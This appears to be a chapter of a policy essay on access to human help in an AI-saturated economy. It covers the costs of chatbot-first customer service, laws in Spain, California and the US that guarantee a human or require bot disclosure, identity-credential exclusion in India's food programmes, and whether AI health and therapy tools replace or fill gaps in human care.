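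Economists call this the problem of damaged goods. In a 1996 paper of that name, Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described manufacturers that spent money to make a product worse so they could sell it cheaply without losing buyers of the better version. IBM, for example, sold a cheaper laser printer that was nearly identical to its standard model but had added instructions to make it print at half the speed. Deneckere and McAfee also showed that such damage can leave everyone better off, because some people can afford only the cheap version. A poor free support line might be defensible on the same grounds if the alternative were no support. But printer buyers could choose between models before paying, whereas someone whose flight has just disappeared from the airline's system has already bought the ticket.

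Competition limits this strategy. With the $15 fee, a failure is profitable only if the customer's annoyance costs the company less than $3.50, and that cost could easily be higher if customers can switch to a rival that answers the phone. Companies whose customers can't leave, such as a local water supplier, have the most to gain from the strategy.

A long queue discourages callers as a fee does, but it raises no revenue. In a survey of 594 consumers quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. Only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. If people behave as they answered, a company could drive away most callers with a ten-minute queue while truthfully advertising free human service.

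### What firms have done

In 2025, Mitchell writes, HP deliberately made callers wait 15 minutes, hoping they would turn to its online help instead. It dropped the policy after its support staff complained about dealing with furious customers.

Airlines have long charged customers to book tickets through a person. The newsletter Elliott Confidential lists domestic phone booking fees of $50 at American, $25 at United and JetBlue, $15 at Alaska and nothing at Delta or Southwest. A booking call probably costs United about as much as it costs Delta, so the fees seem to depend on more than the cost of an agent's time. The airlines that charge also waive the fee for some of their most frequent flyers, whose business they most want to keep. The fees show that some people will pay to talk to a person, but not how many. They are also limited as evidence about AI, because the alternative to calling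 is usually a website rather than a chatbot. Elliott Confidential calls a fee for skipping AI a terrible idea because it amounts to admitting that the AI doesn't work.

Two companies that cut human service soon reconsidered. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had introduced a voice bot, reversed a plan to cut 45 jobs and admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed. Both companies kept using AI. Both cases predate the models of 2026, which fail less often, so a company making the same cuts today might not regret them.

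### Telling customers that they are talking to a bot

A company whose bot passes for a person can avoid much of customers' resistance to bots by not disclosing it. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which bots and human staff made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Bots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as beginners. When customers learned at the start that the caller was a bot, sales fell by about 80%.

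The calls followed a tight script, and the customers had less experience of capable AI than people have now, so the effect may well be smaller today. Customers who call for help also differ from those interrupted by a sales call. Still, the result shows how much a seller can gain by hiding its use of bots, and why a voluntary code would put honest sellers at a disadvantage.

A 2018 California law restricts such deception, but only where someone uses a bot with intent to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A customer service law that the state adopted in September 2026 applies to large businesses regardless of intent. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the makers of chatbots and other AI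 systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

If companies obey these laws, customers get a kind of proof of personhood for free. Someone who calls her insurer and hears no disclosure can conclude that she is probably talking to a person, without an iris scan. This works because the insurer can be found and has a reputation and money to lose. A swindler who imitates the insurer will break the law, so these laws don't help the father with the suspicious video call.

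### Laws that guarantee a human

Spain and California have passed laws that guarantee customers access to a person, which disclosure rules alone don't do. Two US senators have proposed a federal law with the same guarantee.

| | Spain, Law 10/2025 | California, AB 1609 | US, Keep Call Centers in America Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; companies must comply by 28 December 2026 | Signed on 28 September 2026 | Proposed in 2025 |
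| Who must comply | Providers of basic services, and other large companies | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Businesses that provide customer service |
| How fast | 95% of requests, on average, in under three minutes | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or make an appointment | Immediately on request, to a person in the United States |
| Can the company charge? | No | The law does not forbid it | The summary does not mention fees |
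| Enforcement | Consumer authorities; yearly audits | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000, then $10,000 | Federal Trade Commission |

Spain's law is the strictest of the three. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), a company may not use bots as its only form of customer service. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot. She can then ask for a supervisor if she is dissatisfied, and the company may not cut her off because she has waited too long. In a dispute, the company must prove that it obeyed the rules. Banks and phone companies follow their own rules, which also require access to a person.

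Under the law, customer service must be free, and the company may not earn anything from it, directly or indirectly, at customers' expense. This removes the $15 fee from the earlier example, so the company no longer profits from a bad AI. An airline could probably still charge for a new booking by phone, since the law mainly covers questions and complaints from people who have already bought something or received a personal offer.

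The three-minute rule is ambiguous because it combines a percentage with an average. It could require that 95 of every 100 requests each reach a person within three minutes, or that the average wait among those 95 be under three minutes. Under the second reading, 40 people could wait six minutes if the other 55 waited half a minute. Salvador confirmed in October that the compliance deadline had not moved (*Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, 2026), so auditors and courts will soon have to choose between these readings.

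California's law started out much closer to Spain's. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, from Zbur's office, describes a bill that required a live representative within five minutes. Lawmakers raised this to 15 minutes, then asked only for a good-faith effort, and later let companies offer an appointment within one business day instead. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance count as good faith. The law exempts free services, credit reporting agencies and hospitals' dealings with patients. A company that has no phone line at the start of 2027 doesn't have to open one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with five others meant to make daily life easier, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library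 Cards* (2026).

If the survey of 594 consumers is a good guide, most people would give up well before the fifteen-minute limit, so a company could obey the law and still send most callers back to the bot. The penalty may not deter companies from breaking the law. In the earlier example, forcing everyone through the AI saved $2.70 per customer, or $2.7 million for a million customers, which is far more than a single $10,000 penalty. If a court counted each customer who couldn't reach a person as a separate violation, 270 of them would cancel the saving, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. Customers can't sue under the law themselves.

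The federal proposal is as much about jobs as about customers. The Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* says a company would have to give 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad, and could then lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years. Agents abroad would have to disclose their location, and bots would have to identify themselves at the start. In June the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that federal efforts had not yet succeeded. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the senators would have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

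### Would the guarantees raise prices?

Business groups fought the California bill mainly over cost. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in a letter against an early version that time limits would rush agents into mistakes, put them under stress and endanger customers' data. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute limit too rigid. These objections have some merit against Spain's three-minute limit, but much less against California's final law. Its softer wording greatly reduces the burden, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) said of an April draft.

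Mitchell reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that rules of this kind could increase demand for human agents by as much as 30% over two years. In the example, 30 customers in 100 reach a person when everyone starts with the AI. A 30% increase raises that to 39, which happens if about 13% of customers go straight to a person. The average cost per contact then rises from $3.50 to $4.08, which adds $1.16 a year for a customer who contacts the company twice. If the company passed on the whole amount, a phone contract that costs $600 a year would become about 0.2% more expensive. The case in which 60% go straight to a person requires many more agents, because 72 customers in 100 then reach one.

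Mitchell replies that AI can also make human agents cheaper by suggesting answers, filling in forms and summarising conversations. To cancel out a 30% rise in demand, the cost of a human contact would have to fall by about 23%, from $8 to $6.15. That seems achievable in many call centres, but a company could have made the same saving without the law, so the law still adds to its costs. Mitchell's other, stronger reply is that if human contacts are expensive and the company can't block them, it gains more by removing their causes, such as a confusing bill that makes thousands of people call every month.

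Better AI has two opposite effects on what companies lose when customers skip it. If the AI failed only 5% of the time, putting it first would cost $1 per customer, and each person who skipped it would cost the company an extra $7 instead of $4.50. But fewer people would have a reason to skip it. The Assembly committee cites a 2024 survey by Ipsos, a polling company, in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% thought that chatbots solved their problems effectively. Many of these people may have wanted a human only because chatbots were so poor at the time. A legislature could allow for this by requiring companies to publish how often customers ask for a person, and relaxing the time limits if the number falls.

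Customers' software may change these calculations. A 15-minute queue puts off a busy person, but running a program for that long costs almost nothing, so Alice's AI assistant could wait on hold and call her when an agent answers. If the assistant also did the talking, the company would be paying $8 for a human to talk to a machine. California's law gives this right only to natural persons but doesn't specify how a company should recognise one. The company could ask every caller for proof of personhood, but it usually knows who its customers are, so limiting calls per account would be cheaper.

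## Keeping credentials and human help within reach of everyone

A law that guarantees customers a person on the phone doesn't help someone who can't become a customer because she lacks an identity document, a suitable phone or readable fingerprints. Other people have every credential they need but can't afford an hour with a therapist. These problems need different remedies. A refugee seeking medical care, for example, may need both a personhood credential that the clinic's computer recognises and a clinic with enough doctors to see her.

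### People without documents or phones

About 800 million people, roughly one in ten, have no official identity document, according to Eichholtzer's World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (2026). The number was a billion in 2017 and 850 million in 2021. Most live in sub-Saharan Africa and low-income countries, and Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) notes that women are disproportionately affected. Many of those without a document are probably children, since 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have one, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*.

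Most online proofs require more than a paper document. Over 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, have no access to a digital identity that works online. Eichholtzer reports that in Vietnam, 70% own a digital identity but fewer than 20% have ever used it. Men are 11 percentage points more likely than women to own one in Turkey and 9 points more likely in Indonesia, while women are 8 points more likely than men to own one in Mongolia.

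A wallet that needs an expensive smartphone excludes the poorest people. Eichholtzer recommends alternatives such as paper QR codes and wallets that run from a SIM card, and Benin already has a national ID that uses QR codes and works offline. However, a printed code gives its holder less privacy than a nullifier does, because the code is the same at every site.

People without legal residence may own a good phone and have readable irises, but no government will vouch for them. A site that accepts only state-issued wallets excludes them even if the wallets work well.

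### When India made the check compulsory

India's public distribution system provides subsidised food to about 800 million people. In 2016 and 2017 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a biometric match with Aadhaar before a shop could hand over a household's ration. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the change. Of 132 areas, 87 got the new check first, and the other 45 kept the old system until May 2017. The researchers measured leakage, the difference between the amount of food the government sent to the shops and the amount households said they had received.

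The check did not reduce leakage, but it made food harder to collect and cut off some people who were entitled to it. One reason is that there was little identity fraud to stop. In the areas still using the old system, about 20% of the food went missing, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. A fingerprint check can't stop a dealer from giving a customer 15 kilograms of rice when he owes her 20, because she is a real person and her fingerprint will match.

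In July 2017 the state began using the new electronic records to reduce deliveries. If the records showed that a dealer should still have a month's grain, the state sent none. Many dealers had already disposed of the grain, so their customers went without. In the areas that had introduced the check first, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries, received nothing that month. Beneficiaries bore about half of the total cut in deliveries, and the state abandoned the policy within four months. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

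Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that honest people were substantially harmed. Jean Drèze and other researchers, who had done their own survey of 890 households in Jharkhand, dispute this in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India. They point out that the experiment randomised only the biometric check, which brought "pain without gain". The evidence that leakage fell comes from comparing the months before and after the cut in deliveries, and the effect had largely faded within three months. The critics have the stronger argument, though the policy might have done less harm without the sudden cut.

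Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake. The government gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million at different times. The survey data showed that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. Households that had not linked their cards tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

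A minister defended the government in an answer to the Parliament of India, saying that removing duplicate and ineligible cardholders makes room for other needy people because the programme limits how many people it covers. That is a good argument where duplicates are common, which an agency can check by visiting a random sample of cardholders before requiring fingerprint scans.

### Face checks for pregnant women

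In July 2025, India made face recognition compulsory for take-home rations in a nutrition programme for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother who lost her rations because her face no longer matched a photograph taken eight years earlier. She could not update her record because the one-time password went to a phone her husband had taken to a building site in Delhi.

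By the end of 2025, 27.9 million (59%) of the 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the face check, although Rizwan's article gives the share as 52.7%. Not all of the others were denied food by the software, because some centres had none to hand out and some workers fed children whom the app had rejected.

South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that the share of eligible people who had passed the check had risen to 97.87% by June 2026, which left 932,322 who had not. Members of parliament asked how many had missed out on food, but the ministry did not give a number.

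The percentage may be misleading, because workers told Rizwan that supervisors instructed them to delete people who repeatedly failed. If 90 of a centre's 100 beneficiaries pass and the worker deletes eight of the ten who don't, the pass rate rises to about 98%, but no more people get food.

The ministry says that people have to pass the face check only once, that the app can match faces offline, and that a woman can nominate somebody to collect for her. An update in February 2026 also let pregnant and breastfeeding women use other documents if a supervisor approved, but it came seven months after the check became compulsory, which for many women was longer than the rest of their pregnancy.

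### How a small failure rate grows

Suppose a check wrongly refuses 1% of people, and ten services each run their own version with unrelated errors. In a country of 10 million adults, about 960,000 people fail at least one check, but nearly all of them lose access to only one service. If the ten services share a single credential instead, only 100,000 people are refused, but each of them loses access to all ten. Both arrangements produce a million refusals, but someone who has lost her bank account, phone contract and job board together has few ways left to solve the problem.

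Repeating the check makes the problem worse. With a 1% chance of failure each month, 11% of people would fail at least once a year if the failures were random. In practice, the same people often fail repeatedly. A labourer with worn fingertips, for example, gains little from trying again the next month. Drèze and colleagues found that Jharkhand's system caused the most trouble for widows, the elderly and manual workers.

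### What a fallback costs

An issuer can offer these people another route, such as an interview with an official. If a government pays a million adults €200 each and 2% of them cannot pass the normal check, interviewing those 20,000 people at €15 each costs €300,000. If 5,000 cheats also try the interview and staff catch 90% of them, the other 500 collect €100,000. Without the interviews, the government would withhold €4 million from people entitled to it, so the interviews are well worth their cost.

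But cheats will choose whichever route is easiest. If word spread and 50,000 of them applied, and staff caught only half, the government would lose €5 million. It could reduce the loss by having two officials decide each case, rechecking a random sample, and making these credentials expire sooner. Each measure takes staff time, and early expiry is hardest for the people who found it difficult to enrol.

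Free enrolment can also take applicants a lot of time and travel. Rizwan interviewed a pregnant woman who twice travelled four kilometres to update her photograph and was told both times that the server was down. Sending staff to villages on fixed days would cost the government more but spare applicants much of this time and travel.

Several issuers with different methods would leave fewer people out. If a state register and an iris scanner each miss 5% of people, and the failures are unrelated, only 0.25% have neither credential. But someone who lives far from a government office probably lives far from an Orb too. If half the people missed by one issuer are also missed by the other, 2.5% have neither. Competition won't necessarily solve this, because a company that earns its money from banks has little reason to send an Orb to a remote village. A government may have to pay it to do so.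 Sites that accept both credentials also have to tolerate some people having two accounts.

### The right to a human review

Someone whom an automated system rejects may have a right to ask a person to review the decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use biometric data.

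Several things limit what this right is worth to a student whom an Orb mistakes for somebody else:

- The refusal has to matter enough. Losing a hat giveaway would not count, but losing access to banking probably would. The same refusal could therefore become more serious in law as more sites adopt the credential.
- The issuer can say that it refused only a credential, and that the websites shut her out. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A court might treat an issuer the same way.
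- A company can put a person in the loop who approves whatever the computer suggests. Regulators expect the reviewer to have real authority to change the outcome, but an applicant can hardly tell whether he does.
- The reviewer may have little to go on if the issuer, like World, has kept no pictures.

Reviewing refusals need not cost much. If an issuer refuses 10,000 of a million applicants, half of those refused appeal, and each case takes 20 minutes at €30 an hour, the total is €50,000, or five cents per applicant. A review that takes four months is little use to someone who needs food now, so a welfare office should keep paying benefits until the review is finished.

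Article 22 covers decisions, not company. It gives nobody a right to a human teacher, nurse or therapist.

### Richer households buy more human help

In the United States, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth in 2022. Imas points out that the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, where people are a large part of what customers pay for. A category with a ratio of 8.6 would take up twice as large a share of a rich household's spending as of a poor one's.

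Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that households with higher incomes devote a larger share of their total spending to labour-intensive goods and services. This pattern continues near the top of the income distribution. Households earning $250,000 or more spend disproportionately on expensive restaurants, entertainment, education and insurance, even compared with the income bracket just below, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026).

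This is weaker evidence about human contact than it looks, because buyers never meet the makers of many labour-intensive goods. Household surveys also leave out what governments provide. A child at a state school spends the day with a human teacher, but the family may spend almost nothing on education. The gap in spending therefore overstates the gap in contact wherever public services are good. The 2022 survey also predates nearly all use of chatbots, so it cannot show that AI has widened the gap.

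### Who asks a chatbot about their health

A quarter of the more than 5,500 American adults Gallup surveyed between October and December 2025 had used AI for health information or advice, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that most used it alongside a doctor, but about 14 million American adults had skipped a visit after using it.

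Among recent users, 14% said they turned to AI because they could not afford a doctor's visit. According to PhillyVoice, the share was 32% in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning at least $180,000.

Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that, in a June 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, people with higher incomes and more education used AI for health more often. These people can usually see a doctor as well. In an earlier poll, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, and that one in five of these users gave cost or access as a major reason. About 42% of those who asked AI about their physical health never followed up with a professional, though some of them will not have needed to.

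### AI against a person, or AI against nothing

These figures could mean that human contact is becoming a luxury, with doctors for the rich and chatbots for everyone else, or that AI is reaching people who had no help before. Which reading is right depends on what each user would have done without the AI. A woman who could never have paid for a doctor's visit loses no human contact by using a chatbot, but patients do lose it when a clinic replaces its nurses' telephone line with a bot. Gallup's 14 million skipped visits could include people who would otherwise have gone, people who would have put the visit off anyway, and people whom the chatbot rightly reassured.

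| What to measure among poorer people | If AI is replacing humans | If AI is filling a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to human professionals | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Human staff in the services they use | Fall | Stay level |
| People with no help at all | About as many as before | Far fewer |

Experiments also need the right comparison. Shi and colleagues compared an AI with a human stranger but had no group that went without a conversation, so their result can't show how much a chatbot helps a lonely person with nobody to talk to. They do note that people who use AI for emotional support often lack access to a human.

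A 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to the chatbot or to a waiting list. Those with the chatbot improved more. A 2025 World Bank study in Nigeria found that six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot raised pupils' test scores by 0.31 standard deviations compared with pupils who had no such lessons. Teachers supervised those lessons, and staff monitored Therabot's conversations, so neither study tested AI entirely on its own. The studies also can't show whether a human therapist or tutor would have done better.

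Both readings can be true at once. Imagine 100 poor patients, 30 with a therapist and 70 without. A therapist improves a patient's symptoms by 10 points and a chatbot by 4. If all 100 get the chatbot and an insurer then stops paying for the 30 patients' therapists, 70 people gain 4 points and 30 lose 6. The group gains 100 points in total, but human therapy has become a luxury. If the chatbot improved symptoms by only 1 point, the group would lose 200 points. A government that wants the gains without the losses should offer AI to people on the waiting list and monitor whether the insurer starts to treat it as a replacement for therapists.

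The evidence suggests that AI health advice fills a gap for the poorest American users, because so many of them say they could not have paid for a doctor. It does not yet show that AI has replaced many of the doctors they did have. That could change once insurers and public agencies plan their budgets around AI.

### Paying for human staff from taxes

The state can keep human help within reach by providing it, as it does with schools. Suppose 100,000 people need treatment for depression, and ten sessions with a therapist cost €600. Treating everyone with a therapist would cost €60 million. Giving everyone a supervised chatbot at €50 each, plus a therapist for the fifth of patients who need or insist on one, would cost €17 million. If the government has only €17 million, a rule that every patient must see a human would help about 28,000 people and leave 72,000 with nothing. Public money buys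 the most if patients who ask for a human or don't improve have a right to one, with a limit on how long they wait.

Economic growth could make human staff more affordable. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a government that provides a fixed quantity of services. In the model, spending on them falls as a share of the economy whenever output grows faster than the cost of each unit. If output doubled while the cost of a teacher or nurse rose by half, services that now take 10% of output would take 7.5%. But many countries rely heavily on taxing wages, so if automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, tax revenue may fall behind even as the country gets richer.

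### Who would do the work

Many people who now provide paid human contact earn little. *Spillovers from high-skill consumption to low-skill labour markets* describes how skilled Americans, who are short of time, spend a larger share of their budgets on services that replace household work, and how the least-skilled workers disproportionately provide these services. This demand may explain a third of the growth in such jobs among workers without a college education in the 1990s. Brookings' *Who's employed by the lifestyles of the rich and famous?* calls such work "wealth work".

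Rising demand has helped these workers. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that changes in household income explain 210% of the rise in low-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, because they moved spending towards sectors that employ many high- and low-skilled workers. By that estimate, this effect alone would have raised their relative wages by more than twice as much as they actually rose, but other forces pushed them down. AI could also push them down. If it put a million office workers out of a job in a few years, many would look for work in care and hospitality, and wages there could fall even while customers were paying more for service from a human.

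*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) warns that a human premium may never reach the women, migrants and poorer workers who do most care work. An agency that charges an extra €10 an hour for a certified human companion has to share that money with the companion only if companions are hard to replace. Therapists are in a stronger position because the law often requires a licensed person to take responsibility, even when AI does part of the job. For home carers, a government could set minimum pay in its contracts, though this would mean higher taxes or fewer hours of care. It could also require that a certificate belong to the worker rather than the agency, so that she can take it to a better employer.

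Personhood checks can worsen a worker's terms of employment. A migrant carer without papers can work in a family's kitchen, where nobody doubts that she is human, but an online platform that accepts only state credentials would turn her away. She might then use part of her wages to rent someone else's credential.

Staff who help others prove their identity may also bear the cost. Anna, a 59-year-old worker in the Indian nutrition programme whom Rizwan interviewed, earns 10,500 rupees a month. She spends nearly 1,000 of that taking women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the signal is strong enough for the app to verify them.
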